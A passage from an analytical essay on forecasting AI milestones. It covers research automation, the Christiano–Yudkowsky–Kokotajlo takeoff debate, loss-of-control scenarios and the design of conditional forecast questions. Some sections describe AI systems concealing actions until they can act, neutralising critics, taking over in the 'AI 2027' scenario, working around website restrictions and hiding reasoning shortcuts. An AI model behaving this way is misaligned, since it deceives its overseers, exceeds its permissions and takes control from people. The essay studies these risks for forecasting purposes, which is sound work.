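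Adoption adds to the delay. Driverless cars completed a US government desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later most cities still have no driverless taxis. Companies have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new products, and someone has to accept liability when things go wrong. An AI company that automates its own research avoids most of this because it uses the system itself. AI research is therefore more likely to come first if forecasters date both milestones by when AI is used rather than by when it first has the ability.

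Physical limits would remain even after AI had taken over all work. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of forum posts, growth would then depend on how fast factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. One can calculate that speed from government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

### Mathematics moved first, and medicine is slower

In 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is one of the prize problems, and AI had apparently solved another in September. If the 20% chance is spread evenly over the years to 2030, only about 5% falls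 before the proof. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but this one fits the wider underestimation that Todd found.

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. An AI can practise on problems like this millions of times without waiting for real-world results.

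Medicine has no such shortcut. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung-scarring drug it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Better AI could produce more promising drugs and help design shorter trials, but measuring a drug's effect on the lungs over a year would still take a year.

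A milestone called "AI makes a major scientific breakthrough" would cover both mathematics and medicine. AI has already reached it in mathematics, but for medicine a forecaster should specify whether a breakthrough means a promising molecule, a successful trial or an approved treatment, since these can be years apart.

### AI research sped up in 2026, but people still ran it

The best evidence on AI research comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated, based largely on an index of test scores, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,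 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the lower figure misleading.

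METR's findings count against an early bottleneck in computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

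Anthropic was more cautious in the risk report it published in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Someone forecasting from public evidence could easily have dated this milestone several months late.

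Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved in the parts AI was automating. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

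Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help could matter a great deal without making the whole research process much faster. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that the lab also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But a faster release schedule is weak evidence of faster research, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

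OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. That target is much harder to meet than the first, since the researcher would have to work without supervision.

Direct tests suggest that the difference is large. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical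 experiments, which let luck inflate their scores, and then overstated the results. Newer models that had probably read about the human method did better but still didn't match it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test, which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering in six days, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and companies had released stronger models by December. Still, the models failed the only tests here that come close to the milestone.

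AI could double the pace of research without being able to do it alone. Suppose engineering takes half of a researcher's time. If AI does all the engineering instantly, the researcher can finish twice as many projects, even if the AI contributes no ideas. To speed research up much more, AI would have to take over the other half, which includes choosing questions and judging results. More code may not help much. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter describes a team that can test more ideas but finds good ones only about as often as before.

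### The economy had changed little by December 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, according to the trade publication HRD America. Hiring had stalled, but there was no sign of mass job losses. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, so AI may have created more construction jobs than the number of layoffs companies had attributed to it.

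Todd found no large effect on GDP by October either. Even a jump in GDP growth could mislead, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP straight away, before the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. Output per hour of work is a better guide. It grew by an average of about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, but growth can stay above that rate for a year or two for reasons unrelated to AI.

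So AI was speeding up research in at least one leading company before it caused widespread job losses. This fits the research-first view better than Erdil and Barnett's but doesn't refute theirs, because they expected large waves of automation to come before AI could *fully* take over research, and neither had happened.

### What one observed order shows about the next

AI proved a famous conjecture before it transformed the economy. This is weak evidence about whether AI research will be automated before most other jobs, because people on both sides of that question could have expected it. Erdil and Barnett themselves wrote that mathematical reasoning was among the tasks best suited to current models.

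The value of an observation depends on how much more likely it is under one order than under the other. In this example, which uses invented likelihoods, a forecaster starts by giving each order a 50% chance.

| Observation | Chance if AI research comes first | Chance if broad automation comes first | Updated chance that AI research comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 | 90% | 80% | 53% |
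| Progress at a leading AI company doubles by late 2026 | 60% | 30% | 69% |
| AI fails to invent a good training method in October 2026 | 50% | 70% | 62% |

The proof barely changes the forecast, even though it is the most impressive of the three events. The calculation treats the observations as independent once the order is given, which isn't quite right. If AI is bad at inventing methods, research is also less likely to speed up, so a careful forecaster would adjust for this dependence.

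Mathematics came early because computers can check proofs, failed attempts cost little, and nobody outside the field has to change how they work. Software and much of AI research share most of these advantages, though choosing a worthwhile research question does not. Drug trials and factory work have few of them. Forecasters can use these features to predict order but should expect exceptions, because the features are drawn from a single run of history, and law or public opinion could matter more later.

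Some future observations would distinguish the two views much better than another theorem would. The research-first view would become much more plausible if AI agents began inventing training methods as good as the best human ones while employment stayed high. If layoffs spread through sales, administration and customer service while the agents kept failing at open-ended research, the broad-automation view would become more plausible.

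## Weighing whether loss of control comes before rapid economic growth

At the end of 2026, AI had sped up research in at least one leading company, while GDP and employment had hardly changed. A plan to tighten the rules on AI once growth takes off can work only if that happens before the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a loss of control. Since at least 2018, AI safety researchers have argued about which will come first.

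### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual world rate.

His main reason is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. Developers should therefore have very powerful AI some years before they have incredibly powerful AI. He expected the weaker systems to be nearly as useful, and useful enough to produce economic growth of perhaps 50% a year. He also treated growth as a good indicator of other effects, including military advantage. By the time an AI could seize control, the economy would already look strange and governments would probably be alarmed.

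Some historical evidence supports this. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC and based on thin records. But one coincides with the beginning of farming, which is among the few past changes as large as the one forecasters expect from AI.

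Steady progress in AI could still fail the test. As the forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI might contribute little to GDP until shortly before it dominates the economy. Suppose AI and people are perfect substitutes, and people's own output grows by 3% a year:

| Yearly growth in AI's output | AI's output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy over the previous four years | Result |
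|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | About the same as people's | 119% | Passes |
| Fourfold | About half of people's | 67% | Fails |

AI improves smoothly in both rows. In what is evidently his reply under the post, Christiano raises his probability of failing the test from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that in worlds that only just fail. His probability of a truly abrupt jump had fallen below 10%. He expects people and AI to complement each other, which would slow the acceleration, but he also thinks companies might speed it up by putting so much AI labour into AI research.

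Short timelines make the test harder to pass. Suppose AI doubles world output during 2030. The test then requires output to have already doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If output grew by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. Anyone who expects superhuman AI in 2027 or 2028, with explosive growth straight afterwards, should expect this requirement not to be met.

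### Yudkowsky's sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, went through Christiano's essay line by line in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects no period of very fast growth. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

Yudkowsky accepts that slightly weaker systems will come before the decisive one, but he denies that they will have nearly as much effect. He argues that chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Similarly, the first version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to start replacing other methods, but its successor was. Christiano objects to the chimpanzee example because evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make AI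 useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced very general intelligence, so developers might stumble on a similar jump.

He also thinks regulation will keep weaker AI from having much effect on economic statistics. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he argues, and trials and approvals take up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing. Output would then stay near its trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy. Third, he argues that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so a small gain in ability could produce a large change in behaviour.

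These examples show that Christiano's inference can fail. Yudkowsky presents some of them only as possibilities that nobody has ruled out, and such possibilities do not justify confidence in a sudden end. The vaccine example also comes from an unusually regulated industry, whereas software companies can release a better product the same day.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count economic output. If AI systems killed everyone and then built factories across the solar system, output might double in well under a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that GDP would probably still work as a framework if someone could put a dollar value on what such systems made for themselves.

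### Kokotajlo's two thresholds and two delays

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, starts from the observation that advances in AI would cause both events. Each event needs a certain set of abilities, and each follows those abilities after a delay. If *C* is the date when the abilities exist and *L* is the delay, the date of each event is

T = *C* + *L*.

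The point of no return therefore comes first whenever

*L*(growth) − *L*(control) > *C*(control) − *C*(growth).

In words, growth's extra delay has to be longer than its head start in ability. Here are two invented histories, one for each order:

| | Abilities for fast growth | Delay | Growth takes off | Abilities for loss of control | Delay | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow deployment | 2029 | 6 years | 2035 | 2032 | 1 year | 2033 |
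| Quick deployment | 2029 | 3 years | 2032 | 2034 | 1 year | 2035 |

In the first history, AI that could transform the economy exists three years before AI that could end human control, but the point of no return still comes two years before the boom. Kokotajlo uses "acceleration" to mean world economic growth of about 9% a year or more, a much lower threshold than Christiano's.

He argues that uncertainty supports his view, because nobody has shown that the two sets of abilities and the two delays are closely matched. This is a good argument against expecting the events to arrive together, but it gives no reason to expect one of them first, since uncertain delays could just as easily put growth years ahead. His argument for a particular order therefore depends on the specific scenarios.

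### How control could go first

A dangerous AI might be too expensive to change the economy. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Hardly any employer would replace a person with it, but one very capable system costing $1 million a day could effectively control a political faction. But the price would probably fall. If it fell tenfold each year, an hour would cost $10 after three years, so high prices would probably delay rapid growth by a few years rather than decades.

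Seizing political or military power might also be quicker than rebuilding an economy. New products need testing and factories, and must compete with those of established firms that have already paid for theirs. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. But famous conquests are a biased sample, because people remember quick successes better than failures. An AI trying to seize power might also face governments with capable AI of their own.

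In the next scenario, an AI that works against people's wishes might only have to neutralise its opposition, which in Kokotajlo's account is a small group of researchers warning about it. If a faulty safety method had produced the AI, the AI could support the many respected people who already believed the method worked. Neutralising the opposition would take far less time than automating factories. But it would be a point of no return only if later evidence could not revive the opposition. Companies and governments sometimes reverse decisions after an accident, so a forecaster should ask what would stop them from doing so in this case.

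Rival powers might instead keep their best AI from the rest of the economy, as in a cold war. That would delay growth, but a loss of control would still need a separate cause, such as a military system that its owners no longer understood. AI companies have so far had strong reasons to sell their products, although they also keep some models for internal use.

In the scenario that probably fits 2026 best, AI speeds up AI research so much that far more dangerous systems already exist by the time robots and other products from several years earlier finally raise growth. In Kokotajlo's version, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. The scenario's plausibility depends on whether automated research keeps accelerating or runs short of computing power, so a forecaster's view of the research-first argument should also inform their view of this question.

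One objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so some acceleration in growth should come first. In another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo replies that raising world growth noticeably might require automating something like 30% of human tasks. He suspects that by then AI would also have the abilities for at least one route to a point of no return. The 30% is a guess, and the reply works only if the dangerous tasks are not among the last that AI learns.

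He acknowledged in the essay that growth could still speed up at the same time as the point of no return, or years before it. In a later review he was more confident, writing that the point of no return would probably come first. Christiano still disagreed after they talked. He expected AI products to have such short development cycles that companies could deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, before a much better one replaced it.

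### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo offers one historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth did not accelerate sharply until around 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, the point of no return had passed long before economic statistics would have shown unusual growth.

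A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed the economic half of this. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even at the lower rate, the world's population would have multiplied about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while the usual rough estimates are closer to 50 times. So growth was already accelerating when the conquests took place.

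Kokotajlo answered that an observer of world output would first have recognised a new era in about 1700. But he conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years, then again in seven, and observers agree that something has changed only at the end of the seven years. A modern official would notice sooner than that, since growth figures now come out every quarter.

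Another weakness of the analogy is that an AI would start out running on chips and electricity that its potential opponents supply, whereas European empires had their own farms, shipyards and soldiers far from the people they conquered.

### The case for growth first

An AI that wanted lasting control over the physical world would need power stations, chip factories and machines to maintain them. If robots did that work, people would first have to build a great many of them, which would count towards GDP as investment. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee adds that much of what those people know is not written down. He thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

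Even so, a build-up might not show up as faster growth right away. Matthew Barnett noted in a comment to Kokotajlo that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first. A forecaster who treats robots as the warning sign should therefore watch orders for robots and power equipment as well as GDP.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra accepts that AI would have to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but not necessarily to take control. But the number of people it still needed would matter. She points out to Lee that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a takeover could rely on a few whom it had coerced or recruited.

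*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and others, shows how both sides could be partly right. In its darker ending, AI is far better than people at every mental task by December 2027, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the AI loses very little by waiting, because people are unlikely to take back control, and that waiting lets it make extremely sure its robots and factories can run without them. He admitted that the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

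The AI in this story stays inside its company. Lifland thinks an escaped AI would have too few chips to keep up with its rivals and might provoke people into uniting against it. By staying, it gets the company's computers and gains influence over the government as officials come to rely on it. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, followed by a robot-building boom in 2028 and 2029 and then the killing.

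Growth therefore comes after the point of no return and before the visible takeover. Both "growth first" and "loss of control first" could describe this sequence. An official who relied on growth as a warning sign would not see it until 2028, a year too late, and might well mistake it for good news.

### Smaller failures as warnings

Christiano also sees a second safeguard: if weaker AI is in use everywhere, it should fail visibly, and people would respond before a stronger system could do irreparable harm. Yudkowsky doubts that people would respond this way. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he cites Covid, when governments were plainly worried, yet drug regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. He also expects some warnings to look like successes. If an AI starts avoiding actions that its operators would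 notice and dislike, the operators may conclude that it is well behaved.

Events in 2026 gave some support to each view. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. So warnings came before any surge in growth, and at least one led to a response, although it was limited and came from the company itself.

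In the same month, Google described a training run that had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then mentioned fewer shortcuts, but it took a larger share of them without mentioning them. A fall in reported failures can therefore mean that developers have made the failures harder to see. Neither case shows that people were close to losing control, and forecasters should not use the number of incidents to judge how soon that will happen.

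### How each view changes the dependence

| View | Usual order | Dependence between the dates | What a long run of ordinary growth would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Fast growth, then any loss of control | Strongly positive | Loss of control is unlikely soon |
| Yudkowsky | Loss of control, and growth under human control never comes | Loss of control blocks growth | Almost nothing |
| Kokotajlo | Either, more often the point of no return first | Positive, but weakened by separate delays | Slight reassurance |
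| *AI 2027* | Point of no return, fast growth, open takeover | Strongly positive | Little about whether the point of no return has just passed |

Christiano's view and *AI 2027* have similar dependence between the two milestones but opposite orders, so a forecaster has to estimate dependence and order separately. In the formula T = *C* + *L*, faster AI progress brings both dates forward, which creates positive dependence. A change to only one milestone's delay, such as strict licensing of robots, moves only that milestone's date and can reverse the order.

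Suppose the date when AI reaches some general level of ability has a standard deviation, a measure of typical error, of five years. Each milestone then follows after a separate wait with a standard deviation of three years. If these three quantities are independent, the correlation between the two milestone dates is

5² / (5² + 3²) ≈ 0.74.

That is fairly high, but if the wait for growth is one year longer on average and all the errors follow bell curves, the probability that the point of no return comes first is only about 59%. This calculation assumes that both events eventually happen. Someone who takes Yudkowsky's view seriously should separately account for futures in which loss of control happens and growth never does.

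### Observations that would separate the views

If the world economy grew 20% a year while people could still demonstrably switch off or retrain the most capable AI systems, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view and would nearly refute Yudkowsky's main scenario. Ordinary growth is much less informative, because Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both expect it to continue until quite late, and Christiano also expects it while AI is still weak.

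AI companies' revenue should give an earlier signal. The reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests that the world will very likely pass the doubling test if yearly revenue from general AI reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy. If revenue is still in the tens or hundreds of billions by then, the result is much less clear. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies is a better guide than world GDP, though investors could value a company highly for products it has not yet deployed.

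The most useful evidence on loss of control would come from measuring both sides of his formula. Evaluators could test whether AI systems can hide their actions from the people monitoring them, and could track how many people the AI supply chain still needs. If concealment improved quickly while that number stayed in the tens of millions, an AI would still struggle to survive human extinction, but officials could no longer rely on an economic boom as the first warning of a loss of control.

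## Choosing and wording conditional questions

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo disagree more about what one milestone would imply for another than about single dates. A forecaster can record such views by answering conditional questions, which ask how likely one event (the child) is if another (the parent) happens. In "If AI takes over AI research by 2035, how likely is very fast growth by then?", research automation is the parent and growth is the child. There are far more possible conditional questions than anyone could answer, and many are easy to misread.

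### Three milestones need seven numbers

Take three events that may happen by the end of 2035: research automation (R), rapid growth (G) and loss of control (C). Since each either happens or doesn't, there are eight combinations. Their probabilities add up to 100%, so any seven of them determine the eighth. The chain rule builds each combination out of simpler questions:

P(R and G and C) = P(R) × P(G | R) × P(C | R and G),

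where the vertical bar means "given". The forecaster needs one number for R, two for G (with and without R) and four for C (one for each combination of R and G). A fourth event would need eight more. In general, *n* events need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for ten events.

In this invented example, a forecaster gives R a 60% chance. They give G a 30% chance if R happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The fourth column shows the chance of C in each situation.

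| R | G | Chance of this pair | Chance of C given this pair | Pair with C | Pair without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 10% | 1.8% | 16.2% |
| Yes | No | 42% | 8% | 3.36% | 38.64% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% | 2% | 0.016% | 0.784% |
| No | No | 39.2% | 1% | 0.392% | 38.808% |

The overall chance of rapid growth is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 18.8%. The "Pair with C" column adds up to 5.6%, the overall chance of loss of control.

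Of the four estimates for C, the 8% deserves most of a forecaster's time. Doubling it would raise the overall chance of C from 5.6% to 8.9%. In the row below, rapid growth without automated research, raising the estimate from 2% to 20% would raise the overall chance only to 5.7%, because that row has a probability of just 0.8%.

Some questions can also be combined. In this table, growth makes little difference to the chance of C once the forecaster knows whether R has happened, so the forecaster could use one chance of C for all futures with R and another for all futures without it. This would cut the seven numbers to five. This is the idea behind Bayesian networks, diagrams that link each event only to the events that bear on it directly.

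### Recovering the order

The table shows which events have happened by the end of 2035 but not their order. For example, the 1.8% for all three events combines six possible orders.

Suppose an official wants to know whether loss of control (C) will come before rapid growth (G). In 3.8% of futures, C has happened by 2035 and G hasn't, so C is first. In another 1.8%, both have happened, but the table doesn't show which came first. The chance that C happens by 2035 and comes before G is therefore between 3.8% and 5.6%. The chance that G does so before C is between 17.0% and 18.8%. Growth seems more likely to come first only because loss of control is unlikely by 2035. The futures with both events matter most to anyone hoping to use growth as a warning of loss of control, and the table doesn't give the order in those futures.

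Forecasters can get at the order in several ways:

- **Ask about several dates.** If R has happened by 2030 and G happens between 2031 and 2035, their order is clear. But with two dates each event has three possible outcomes, so three events need 26 numbers, and events in the same period remain unordered.
- **Ask which comes first.** The possible answers for G and C are "growth first", "loss of control first", "both in the same year" and "neither by 2035". This takes only three numbers but gives no information about the length of the gap.
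- **Ask about the delay after the first event.** For example, if R happens, how likely is G within two, five or ten years of it? McCaslin and colleagues list a question of this type among the most popular on Metaculus in July 2024: "Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?"

Questions about delay also remove an ambiguity in the 30% chance of growth given R. It could mean that automated research usually fails to produce rapid growth, or that rapid growth always follows, but after a delay of several years. If R is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2035 and rapid growth always comes exactly six years later, only a third of the futures with R would contain rapid growth by 2035. Forecasters with these two beliefs would give nearly the same probability of rapid growth by 2035, but very different probabilities of rapid growth within ten years of R.

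### Interviews that look for good parents

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested one way of choosing parent questions. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues built what they call conditional trees, simple Bayesian networks that lead from near-term events to a distant outcome. The outcome in this case was AI causing human extinction by 2100. The method had four steps:

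1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, starting with their estimate of the chance of extinction.
2. Each person thought of events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The events had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The person chose the best one, gave a new estimate supposing it happened, and usually did the same for two later dates.
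3. A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions.
4. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

Separating the second and third steps makes sense, because experts know what would change their minds but have little practice at writing questions. Several said the interview had made them think in new ways. But the researchers began with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, which didn't suit people who expected fast progress. Interviewees also tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over more likely but duller ones. The interviewers wished they had asked the experts during the interview how likely each event was.

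### How much an answer is worth

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. A question scores low if its event would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change the forecast.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*, it is

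H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. The value of learning R for a forecast of C is the entropy of C now, minus its average entropy once the answer is known:

VOI = H(P(C)) − [P(R) × H(P(C | R)) + P(not R) × H(P(C | not R))].

In the invented case, the chance of C is 5.6% overall, 8.6% if R happens and 1.0% if it doesn't. The entropies are 0.310, 0.423 and 0.082 bits, so the value of learning R is

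0.310 − (0.6 × 0.423 + 0.4 × 0.082) ≈ 0.023 bits.

That number means little on its own, partly because someone who is already almost certain about C has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the entropy of C, which is the most that anyone could learn about C. The resulting percentage of maximum is about 7.5% for R but only 1.5% for G. An official worried about loss of control should therefore find out about automated research first.

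The two values can't be added together, because the answers give overlapping information. For someone who already knows whether R has happened, learning about G removes less than 0.2% of the original uncertainty about C. A list of the ten highest-scoring questions could therefore contain ten versions of one good question.

Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative by this measure as popular questions from forecasting platforms (p = .025, so a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. The best platform question scored 0.28% of the maximum, and popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models scored almost zero.

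The factor of nine is only a rough comparison. The platform questions were chosen for popularity, and people often enjoy forecasting things that tell them little about extinction. The same eight superforecasters helped select the shortlist and then rated it, which probably favoured the interview questions. One person also had a large influence on the results. The "administrative disempowerment" question, about AI systems cutting people off from money, voting or movement, averaged 3.55% of the maximum score. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so the question scored 25% of the maximum with that forecaster. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%.

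The larger problem is that these scores measure how much people *expect* to learn. Nobody knows whether their forecasts will change by that much in 2030, or whether they should. The method is still a sensible way to find candidate questions, and a shorter version with one or two questions per interview would probably keep most of the benefit.

AI can also help suggest questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 293 questions from a prediction market. For each one, a model had to propose a smaller question whose answer would arrive within a 30-day period and help forecast the main question. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer arrived with its average in the 24 hours after. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a random moment and 0.129 for the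 moment when the market moved most, which nobody could have known in advance. Scores closely tracked the models' general ability, so the stronger models released since would probably do better.

### Parents that are unlikely or vague

Forecasters find it hard to reason about a world that seems almost impossible. A forecaster who is asked about loss of control in a future with rapid growth but no automated research must first invent a reason for the growth, and the answer will depend on that reason. The 10% minimum in the interviews helps avoid this problem, but it also excludes rare events that account for much of the risk. For those events, it may be better to ask for the probability that the parent and child both happen.

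Unlikely parents also produce forecasts that nobody can score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes observable conditions from unobservable, counterfactual ones. If R happens by 2035, forecasters can score the 30% chance of growth given R, but they can never score the 2% chance of growth without R.

When the parent is vague, people picture different worlds and then appear to disagree about the child. In one question, McCaslin and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that no "aligned" AGI, roughly one that reliably does what people intend, would exist by 2070. On average, this made experts think extinction was 1.5 times as likely as before, while superforecasters thought it was 0.8 times as likely. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters were mostly imagining a world without any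 AGI. If so, a better question would separate "AGI exists, but none of it is aligned" from "AGI doesn't exist".

"If AI does not take over AI research by 2035" is vague in the same way. It covers a worldwide ban, a war over chip factories, a technical dead end and a project that succeeds in January 2036. A forecaster can split the parent or ask people to write down the main reason they imagined, which at least shows where their reasons differ.

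Small differences in wording can also change how informative a parent question is. In Dai and colleagues' data, one main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of December. One model's parent question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest *and charge* one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already taken the news into account, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. Among pairs of very similar questions with numerical thresholds, 84% used different thresholds. For AI milestones, this suggests choosing the earliest event that would change the forecast, because an official statistic may confirm in 2037 what everyone learned from a company's behaviour in 2033.

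### Predictable mistakes in answering

Some mistakes occur even when the wording is clear. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) reviews the psychology of judging how uncertain quantities depend on each other. One common mistake is to swap the parent and the child. For example, doctors have confused the chance of a positive test given a disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test.

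In the invented case, the chance of R given C is 93%, while the chance of C given R is under 9%. Someone who has just read a vivid story in which automated research leads to disaster could easily mistake one for the other. Counts make the difference easier to see. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 600 contain automated research, about 56 contain loss of control, and about 52 contain both. Those 52 are about 93% of the futures with loss of control but under 9% of the futures with automated research.

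The word "and" also causes errors, because some people take it to mean "and then". The correct answer to "What is the chance of automated research and rapid growth?" is 18%, but a person who assumes the research has been automated and judges only the growth will answer 30%.

People also give higher probabilities when they can see a cause. Werner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Seventy-five people correctly answered that the two are equally likely, but 69 chose the first and only 21 chose the second. People also find a story more probable when it is easy to imagine.

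Forecasters can easily picture automated research leading to new inventions, new factories and rapid growth. So before they give a number, it helps to have them describe a future in which the parent event happens and the child event doesn't. For example, AI might run all the research while drug trials, planning permission and a shortage of power stations hold back the economy. Recruiting experts from different fields helps for the same reason.

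### Multiplying a long chain of stages

The chain rule is always correct, but it produces very low probabilities if the forecaster forgets to update at each step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied it to ten steps that they thought necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Each probability supposes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

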